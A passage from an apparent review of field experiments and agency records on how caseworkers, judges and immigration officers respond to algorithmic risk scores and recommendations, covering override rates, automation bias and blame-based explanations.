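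Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of advice across all cases, including those where the official already agreed with it. To identify the cases where the advice conflicted with her judgment, researchers must record that judgment before she sees the advice, as in the laboratory. If they don't, they can still estimate how often the two conflict, as long as the software calculates its advice for every case, by counting how often officials who have not seen the advice decide differently from it. But this count does not show which officials in the other group changed their minds.

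### Swiss caseworkers and a forecast of unemployment

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) report an experiment that did record the officials' judgment first. It took place in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. The canton wanted to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. After first meeting each person, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, job search and salary expectations, and predicted how many days it would take them to find a job. An algorithm combined the caseworker's answers with administrative data to make a separate prediction. Each caseworker then saw the algorithm's prediction, displayed on a coloured "barometer", for a random half of her cases.

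The algorithm was very poor at predicting how long people would stay unemployed. It explained less than 1% of the variation, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. When the algorithm's predictions for two people differed by 100 days, their actual durations differed by about 4 days on average, compared with 33 days when the caseworkers' forecasts differed by that much. Caseworkers who disagreed with the algorithm usually had good reason to keep their own view, but could not have known this at the time.

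Arni and Körtner also apply a more lenient test, which counts a prediction as helpful if it differed from the caseworker's forecast in the same direction as the actual duration did. About 60% of predictions passed, but this is little evidence that the algorithm could predict durations, because useless predictions can pass too. If the caseworker's forecast, the algorithm's prediction and the actual duration were three unrelated numbers drawn from the same distribution, the caseworker's forecast would be the highest or lowest of the three two-thirds of the time, and in all of those cases the prediction would count as helpful.

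### How far the caseworkers moved

About three months later, the caseworkers gave a second forecast. Those who had seen the algorithm's prediction lowered their forecasts by about 8 days more on average than those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calculations from the published coefficients show how caseworkers responded to sharp disagreement. Seeing the prediction lowered the later forecast by about 18 days when the caseworker had first expected more than 180 days and the algorithm predicted 90 or fewer. It raised the later forecast by about 5 days when the caseworker had first expected 90 days or fewer and the algorithm predicted more than 180. The two forecasts were at least 91 days apart in all these cases, so caseworkers closed at most about a fifth of the gap when the algorithm's prediction was lower than theirs and about a twentieth when it was higher.

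These estimates are rough. Only 1,174 cases, or 37%, had both forecasts, and the missing cases probably include many people who had already found work. Caseworkers can also learn a great deal about a client in three months. Those without the algorithm revised their forecasts too, often by more than the algorithm changed anyone's. A second forecast made right after the prediction appeared might have shown a larger response.

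Caseworkers also seem to have responded more to good news than to bad, although the bad news was closer to the truth. Both they and the algorithm underestimated how long unemployment would last, the caseworkers by an average of 82 days and the algorithm by 65. Caseworkers did not learn to expect longer unemployment in general, which was the only thing they could have learned from the algorithm.

### More meetings for the "easy" cases

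The predictions had a clearer effect on what caseworkers did. Arni and Körtner examined four actions: assigning someone to a training or work programme, setting the number of job applications required, imposing sanctions, and holding a second meeting within 30 days. Only the use of early second meetings changed noticeably. When the algorithm predicted a spell of 90 days or less, seeing the prediction made an early second meeting about 6 percentage points more likely. When it predicted a longer spell, seeing the prediction made almost no difference. The canton had wanted caseworkers to give more attention to people with longer predicted spells.

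The effect also depended on what the caseworker had expected. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of an early second meeting, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Caseworker's own forecast | Algorithm predicted 90 days or fewer | Algorithm predicted 91–180 days | Algorithm predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or fewer | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
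| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

The largest change came when the algorithm and the caseworker both predicted a quick return to work, so advice can change what an official does even when it matches her own judgment. Most studies of automation bias would miss this effect because they test whether officials abandon their own judgment.

People with short predictions who received this extra attention also found work sooner. Showing the prediction raised the share who had left unemployment for a job within three months by about 7 percentage points, and their later earnings did not fall as a result. There was no clear sign of harm to people with long predictions. The extra effort went to people whom the algorithm had labelled as easy to place, but that label was largely wrong, since in the group whose predictions were not shown, people with short predictions were no more likely than those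 with medium ones to find work within three months.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the result on meetings. The difference between short and medium predictions has a p-value of just under .01, but it is one of eight comparisons across the four actions. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time. The public registry entry, Arni's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), is dated more than a decade after the fieldwork, so it doesn't show that the researchers chose their tests in advance. Finally, each caseworker had some clients whose predictions were shown and some whose predictions were hidden. She may have made time for the extra meetings by seeing less of the second group, which would exaggerate the difference.

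### Blame as an explanation

Arni and Körtner explain the misdirected effort with a model of blame. Suppose that a caseworker expects a client to stay unemployed for *D* days without extra help, and that she chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which shortens the expected spell to *D*(1 − *e*). She dislikes long spells, with a strength *a*, and she dislikes effort, at a cost of *c* × *e*² ÷ 2. If nothing else matters to her, her best choice is

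*e* = *aD* ÷ *c*.

Her effort rises with *D*, so she does most for the people likely to be unemployed longest, which is what the canton intended.

Now suppose that her supervisor can see the algorithm's prediction of *p* days. Before, the supervisor could not easily tell whether a long spell came from a difficult client or a lazy caseworker. With a prediction to compare it to, a long spell looks much worse if the algorithm had called the case easy. In the model, the supervisor expects the client to find work within *k* × *p* days, where *k* says how much leeway he allows, and blames the caseworker if the spell is longer. To keep the expected spell within that limit, she needs an effort of at least

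*e* = 1 − *kp* ÷ *D*.

Suppose an official expects a client to need 80 days, and her supervisor allows no leeway (*k* = 1). To avoid blame, she needs an effort of 0.125 if the algorithm predicts 70 days and 0.25 if it predicts 60. If it predicts 80 or more, she needs no extra effort. The same client therefore gets more help when the prediction is shorter. If the fear of blame is strong enough, it outweighs the ordinary motive to help those who need it most.

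This simple version does not explain why the caseworker's own expectation mattered. Arni and Körtner therefore add luck, so that effort improves her chances of meeting the limit but no longer guarantees it. Extra effort is then most valuable when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose the limit is 60 days. A client she expects to find work in 20 days will probably meet it anyway, and one she expects to need 200 will probably miss it whatever she does. But if she expects a client to need about 65 days, another meeting could bring the client under the limit and save her from blame. On this account, a short prediction leads to the most effort when the caseworker also expects a short spell of unemployment, which matches the largest figure in the table.

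The main rival explanation is cream-skimming, in which officials concentrate on easy clients because these produce good results for little work. Fribourg's caseworkers had some reason to do this, since the Swiss index for judging employment offices gives half its weight to rapid return to work, and most caseworkers either had written targets tied to such measures or discussed them with their supervisors. If they were cream-skimming, they should also have used their own forecasts to pick easy clients when they saw no prediction. But Arni and Körtner found that, without predictions, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly.

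This is good evidence against the usual form of cream-skimming, but it does not rule out another. A caseworker may want to concentrate on easy clients but not trust her own judgment of who they are. A prediction that matched her judgment could give her the confidence to act on it, so the pattern would appear only when she saw predictions. Arni and Körtner also acknowledge that they did not measure which clients the caseworkers thought would benefit most from help.

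The blame model also has problems. The expected spell can be just as close to the limit when both forecasts are medium, so extra effort should be valuable there too. In those cases, however, seeing the prediction reduced early meetings by 7 points, a statistically significant fall. More importantly, the model assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions when they judged caseworkers, and the experiment did not measure whether they did. A direct test would randomly vary whether supervisors can see the predictions. The answer matters to agencies because software that recommends an action can instead reduce blame. The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations shielded judges from blame if they followed them.

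### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether judges received a risk score at bail hearings. A judge can release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money with the court to go free. The score comes from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

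Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found from preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later analyzed 1,891 cases and found that this small overall effect was the net result of two opposite changes (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

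| Recommendation | Cash bail imposed, recommendation hidden | Cash bail imposed, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge imposed cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. A court that monitored only that rate would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

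The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. The difference of 5.6 points means that seeing the recommendation prevented a little under a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred, assuming that it never led the judge to disagree when they would otherwise have agreed. When the judge saw the recommendation and still overrode it, the decision was usually more lenient. The judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond.

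It is hard to tell whether these changes improved the decisions, because if the judge imposes cash bail on a man, nobody can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only the difference in errors between cases with the recommendation and cases without it. Suppose that, without the recommendation, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 of every 100 people, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 15 do not. With it, the judge again gives 75 signature bonds, but 63 people stay out of trouble and 12 do not, so the judge has released 3 fewer people who caused trouble. Because the draw made the two groups alike, each contains about the same number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, so 3 fewer of them must have received unnecessary cash bail. The total number of errors has fallen by 6, although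 nobody knows the original total.

In the real data, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool did and did not recommend cash bail, and found no sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to reject it.

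These comparisons depend on how much each kind of error matters. Only about 5% of the people in the study were involved in new violent crime. If violent crime is the only concern, a judge who never imposed cash bail would be wrong only about 5% of the time, and any tool that recommends it for a third of people will look inaccurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated how bad an unnecessary cash bail must be, relative to a release that goes wrong, before the judge's unaided decisions are clearly preferable to the tool's. It must be at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that leads to a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one that leads to a violent crime. For someone who would accept ten unnecessary demands for cash to prevent one violent crime, the judge's decisions are not clearly better than the tool's, although no weighting in the range tested clearly favoured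 the tool.

Dane County's results come from interim data and, in effect, a single judge, but they fit the wider literature on courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which a tool seems to have helped even though workers did not follow it more closely. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The score predicted the chance that the agency would place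 the child in foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

The February 2026 version of the analysis covers 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills linked the children's records to statewide hospital data and combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. Children whose teams had access to the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index (p = .046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 0.6% with access to the score, compared with about 1.5% without it.

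The evidence for these benefits is encouraging but not conclusive. The estimate for injuries is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 43% to a 2% increase. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1%. Some results have changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, Grimon and Mills put the fall in injuries at 29%. They also previously reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but that significance came from a software error. The current estimates still point to smaller differences, but they are not statistically distinguishable from no change.

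### Better decisions without closer adherence

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and in both groups high-scoring children were hardly more likely than others to be investigated. Sending investigators to high-scoring families therefore does not explain how the score saved children from injury. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate as scores rose. They traced that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool, and have since removed those children from the analysis.

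The tool changed which children the teams chose at any given score. To show this, Grimon and Mills compared the children whom teams decided not to investigate. The agency left these children alone, so any difference in their later harm should reflect the teams' choices. Children passed over by teams that had the score came to less harm (p just under .07). When teams did choose to investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of children if the team had the tool and 6% if it did not.

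The clearest evidence about disagreement comes from children who had the highest possible score, 20, but whose cases teams chose not to investigate. Without the tool, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so teams were missing some who were in serious danger. With the tool, the figure was only about 0.1, though this difference, too, is just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Teams that saw a score of 20 and still decided against an investigation were apparently much better at judging when that was safe.

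The score predicted risk but did not recommend whether to investigate, so these decisions were not quite overrides. State law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history, and it forbids one if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children had also had a recent investigation, so another might have done little for them. A team could accept that a child was at high risk and still reasonably decide that an investigation would not help.

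The tool's design may have made it easier for workers to disagree with it sensibly. They knew that the algorithm did not use the new allegation, so they could treat the score as a summary of the past and add the caller's report without counting the same evidence twice. The caseworker with the employer's letter could not rule out double-counting.

Notes from the meetings give this explanation some support. With the score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words that compare current events with past ones. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from cases where the notes showed uncertainty, with a question mark or a word such as "unclear". But the notes are brief and uneven, and the researchers chose which words to count, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

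Grimon and Mills go further and conclude that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial did not test the algorithm alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the workers did slightly better for plausible values of the benefit of an investigation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial better supports the narrower claim that forcing teams to investigate every child with a very high score would probably have added little once the teams could see the scores.

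A newer trial suggests that seeing a score does sometimes bring officials' decisions closer to it. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, randomly giving supervisors access to a risk score. Access increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The results may differ from Colorado's partly because the Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while the Colorado teams were deciding whether to open an investigation. How closely officials follow a score probably depends on what they are deciding and what else they know.

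### Comparing the trials

Officials in Fribourg, Dane County and Colorado resisted contrary advice much more than the food-assistance caseworkers in Los Angeles, whose accuracy halved when a chatbot gave them wrong answers. One likely reason is that they had already formed their own view. The Fribourg caseworkers had met the client and written down a forecast, and the Colorado teams had heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The Los Angeles caseworkers saw the chatbot's answer together with the question. The type of decision may also matter, since a caseworker can't look up in a rulebook how long someone will be unemployed.

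How closely officials followed the advice was a poor measure of the advice's effects. In Dane County, agreement with the advice rose but accuracy did not improve. In Colorado, decisions followed the score no more closely than before, yet children seem to have come to less harm. In Fribourg, caseworkers barely moved their forecasts towards the algorithm's, but their meetings changed.

Unlike experiments with planted errors, the trials cannot show whether an official was right to disagree with the algorithm in a particular case, because the official's response changes the outcome that would have tested the advice. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a client will be unemployed for 200 days, and a caseworker who doubts the prediction helps the client find a job in 60. The algorithm was not necessarily wrong, because the client might have taken 200 days without that help. Averages across many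 cases can show that decisions improved, as they seem to have done in Colorado, but not which overrides were good.

These experiments also reveal little about the warning signals. Even Fribourg's records contain only the number of days a caseworker expected, not whether she based it on a job offer in the file or a vague impression. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, came closer to caseworkers' reasoning by studying verbatim transcripts of their discussions. They found that workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. In a trial, averaging over all scores could make this look like a weak response to every score.

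Recording an official's view first also has a drawback, because it makes her form a judgment she might otherwise have skipped, as Skitka's students seem to have skipped checking the gauges. Fribourg's caseworkers may therefore have judged more independently than if they had only been shown the barometer. A trial could measure this effect by asking only a random half of officials for a forecast before showing all of them the prediction.

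## Records of tools in daily use

Agencies' own records cover far more decisions than any experiment, over a period of years. Reporters and auditors most often quote the override rate, the share of all cases in which an official rejects the tool's output. Like the adherence rate, it means little unless one knows how often the advice conflicted with other evidence. The override rate is often very low, but that alone does not prove critics' claim that human oversight is a formality. Researchers got better evidence from a software fault in Pennsylvania and from American courts, where they found ways to judge whether officials overrode the right cases.

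### Three low rates and their sources

From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to a widely repeated figure, clerks changed the result in fewer than 1% of cases. But the profiles were broad, and Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives their shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. With two thirds of people in one profile, a clerk could think the software had misjudged someone and still agree with the category. The software also relied on interview answers chosen from fixed lists, including 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who disliked the likely result may have been able to pick a different answer, which would have changed the profile without counting as an override. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes criticism of the system from campaigners, judges and a human rights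 watchdog, after which the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. Officials said that police accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) gives the same percentage but attributes it to a 2014 study, so the figure may describe what police did more than a decade ago. The report also says that officers can override a score by raising it. If they only raise scores, a 5% override rate doesn't show what they do when a score seems too high.

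Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, repeats the 95% figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". According to the audit text that the AI Incident Database reproduces, officers raise the risk less often when they feel overworked. Their workload doesn't affect how much danger a woman is in, so if this is right, some officers are following scores that they would have changed on a quieter day.

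RisCanvi, a tool in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that inmates will reoffend. Staff interview each inmate every six months and enter the results, and about a hundred "validators" then decide whether the risk level fits. Reports have put the share of changed results at about 3%. The best-documented figure is an estimate by Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, who told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm and the validators agree "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This is consistent with 3% but less exact. Some of the agreement may come from confusion, since an audit reported by Euronews (2024) found that frontline staff were unsure how the tool arrived at the final risk level.

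### Overrides among conflicting cases

Suppose that two offices each handle 1,000 cases with a tool, and that officials in each override it 25 times.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in which real evidence conflicts with the advice | 50 | 500 |
| Overrides | 25 | 25 |
| Override rate, all cases | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Override rate, conflicting cases | 50% | 5% |

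Officials in office A reject the advice in half of the cases where they have a reason to, while those in office B almost never do, yet both offices have the same overall override rate of 2.5%. The override rate among conflicting cases is more useful, and is calculated by dividing the overall rate by the share of cases with a conflict (2.5% ÷ 5% = 50% in office A). This assumes that every override happened in a conflicting case. If 5 of office A's 25 overrides were slips or hunches in files with no contrary evidence, the rate among conflicting cases would be 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

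None of the published figures includes the share of files with conflicting evidence, so readers cannot tell from VioGén's 5% how often officers acted on such evidence. If one file in ten contained a serious reason to think the score too low, officers acted in half of those files, but if half of all files contained one, they acted in only a tenth of them.

The tool's error rate cannot be used in place of that share, because most of the errors became visible only after the rating was made. A 2014 report on RisCanvi found that the tool had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the medium and high ratings were false alarms. Together, these figures imply that the rating turned out wrong for about 41% of inmates, roughly eight times the largest share of ratings that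 validators change. But a validator reading a file cannot know that an inmate will stay out of trouble, and a "medium risk" rating does not predict that he will reoffend.

The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. A review of deaths can show that low scores sometimes had terrible consequences, but someone would have to read each file as it stood at the time to learn how many of those 55 contained a warning that an officer passed over.

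### A rate of under 1% in New York

How often officials had reason to disagree with a tool can be roughly estimated in one case. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool to advise officers whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE's New York office had departed from the tool's advice less than 1% of the time since 2017. According to a lawsuit against the agency, immigration judges later released on bond about 40% of the people it had detained. If there was a good argument against detention in each of those cases, officers overrode the tool in fewer than 3% of them.

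That estimate has weaknesses, since the 40% comes from the agency's opponents and a judge may hear evidence that the arresting office never had. The tool could also no longer suggest bond. An analysis of its data in a court declaration, published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), found that ICE had removed that option in about February 2015. Even so, the gap between 1% and 40% is hard to explain by a shortage of conflicting cases.

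*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses ICE's national records to study a change made on June 5, 2017, when the agency stopped its risk assessment tool from ever recommending release. Before then, officers had overridden the tool's advice to release someone well over half the time, and its advice to detain someone almost never. This pattern isn't good evidence of automation bias, because officers who trusted the software too much would have followed both kinds of advice. These officers seem to have favoured detention and followed the tool when its advice matched that preference.

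After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases officers did order. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Because the change happened overnight, Hausman could compare decisions made just before and just after it, when the people arriving should have been similar. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing recommendation alone.

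An override rate can also change when officials' behavior does not. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, and 7.6% after ICE altered the algorithm in 2014. ICE may have brought the software closer to what officers were already doing, so the drop alone does not show that they had grown complacent.

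The direction of the advice matters in courts too. Hausman compares the ICE officers with judges in two other studies.

| Officials | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode harsh advice |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | 12% | Over half |
| Sentencing judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |

A single rate for each row would hide the pattern. Hausman suggests that ICE officers stand out because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

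### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

The closest thing to an experiment with planted errors in a working agency happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

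The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those in which the law or an open investigation left the worker no choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

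Workers sent 66% of all cases with the mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of the cases that had the label only because of the fault. The difference between correct and false labels must be somewhat larger than these 9 points, because the 66% includes cases with false labels. Still, workers investigated cases with false labels more often than referrals overall, of which they investigated only about 45%.

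Workers did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the understated group, and for about 15% of those they visited in the other group, which suggests that the workers had picked out families with serious problems. Workers showed no similar skill with overstated scores, except at the very top of the scale.

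The faulty inputs partly explain this. When a query wrongly returned a zero for a family's past contact with child protection, workers could still open the correct history in the county's data system, and they also had the information from the call. All of them had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. The tool showed a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to look at the records.

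Workers may have investigated more of the understated cases without noticing anything wrong with the tool. A worker who ignored the score and judged every call from the records would have done the same, because those families had worse histories. Workers did not ignore the tool entirely, since they investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before the county adopted the tool and 71% afterwards. Oddly, the rate among those cases was about the same whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. The tool may have encouraged workers to pay more attention to family history in general, or something else may have changed in 2016, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of such a change in the county's policies or the calls it received.

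A second accident of this kind occurred in Maryland, where people made arithmetic mistakes when working out the sentences recommended by state guidelines. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize research on these mistakes, writing that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The hotline workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. Officials who seem skilled at catching errors can therefore partly be following a standing preference, for investigating at the hotline and for leniency in sentencing, which leads them to correct mistakes in one direction and let through those in the other.

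### Recommendations as cover in Kentucky

When someone is arrested in Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides within minutes whether to require money for the person's release. Before June 2011, officers could tell judges whether a scoring system rated the person as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then added a recommendation to release everyone rated low or moderate without money bail. Judges could still refuse by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

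The economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied this law, found that its effects were smaller than reformers had hoped and faded over time. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied the effect of the recommendation itself, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The scoring method stayed the same during this period. High-risk cases received no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened to other cases without the recommendation. Relative to the high-risk cases, bail without money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. As a check, Albright also compared cases just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the law, and found a rise of about 40%.

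The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change might have come from judges who had not used it before. To estimate how often judges had already been using the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in decisions there implied that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the upper boundary. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so this result does not contradict Stevenson's finding that the effect faded.

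Albright's explanation is blame, as in the model that Arni and Körtner proposed for Swiss caseworkers. In simplified form, a judge requires money bail when

*q* × *B* > *j* × *D*,

where *q* is the chance that the person would miss court or be rearrested if released without it, *B* is the blame the judge would then face, *j* is the chance that money bail would keep the person in jail, and *D* is what jailing someone costs the judge. Suppose that *q* is 0.2, *B* is 3, *j* is 0.5 and *D* is 1. The left side is 0.6 and the right side 0.5, so the judge requires money. Now the legislature recommends release, and the judge can point to the law if anything goes wrong. If that lowers *B* to 2, the left side falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the person. The judge's opinion of the risk has not changed at all.

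The results are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations only convey information, because the judges mostly had the information already. They are weaker evidence that blame explains the judges' decisions, since a judge might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. Albright (2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the policy widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

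### Virginia judges with other aims

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cut-off produced a recommendation to divert the person from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the recommendation, but they diverted fewer than half of the offenders who received it.

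Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for those with low scores. The change should have reduced crime if the scores helped judges identify dangerous people, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason judges overrode the tool was the defendant's age. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less culpable. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of these overrides were mistakes if reoffending is all that counts. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance has not made a bad prediction, and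 better information about risk would not change her mind.

### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

Bail decisions allow a cleaner test, at least where judges must by law consider only whether the person will miss court or be rearrested. But as in Dane County, nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released. Looking only at released people is misleading because judges chose whom to release.

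In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. Some overrides could reflect a preference for releasing more or fewer people than the tool's designers wanted. To set such preferences aside, the researchers compared misconduct rates among the defendants each judge released with those among the defendants the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share.

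Comparing a judge with an algorithm requires knowing how everyone below a given risk score would have behaved if released, including people whom judges detained. This can be estimated because the court's rota assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Suppose that among people below some score, one judge releases 80%, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 90% and the figure is 18%, and a third releases 95% and it is 19%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 20%, so an algorithm that released this group would have that misconduct rate. If a judge who releases the same overall share of defendants has a rate of 22%, her choices led to a rate 2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

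In the real data, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to tell which judges belong in which group. The method also depends on extrapolating the line correctly, though other ways of extrapolating it gave similar results. Separate analyses of violent crime and of different age groups also gave similar results, which makes it less likely that these judges were pursuing other aims, as Virginia's judges were.

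Most of these judges decided before the hearing, from a report that listed the score, the facts behind it and some facts the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges overrode the algorithm about as often as better ones, and for similar-looking defendants, but they handled the additional facts differently. They put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little on warnings from pretrial staff, such as one about a threat to a victim, which predicted more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for serious violence while on release.

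### Why overrides helped in one place and hurt in another

The hotline and bail studies used different measures. The first seems to show that overrides catch a tool's errors, and the second that they mostly add new ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether hotline workers rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones. They did not test whether the county would have done better by always following the correct scores. As the opening section showed, that can be true even when officials reject wrong scores more often than correct ones.

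The errors also differed in kind. In Allegheny County, the tool used incorrect values for facts that were recorded correctly in another database. A bail score that proves wrong usually contains no such mistake. The person belonged to a group with a 20% risk and fell within that 20%, and there may have been nothing in any file to indicate that. Officials have a much better chance of correcting a false input than of predicting which individuals will be exceptions to a sound forecast.

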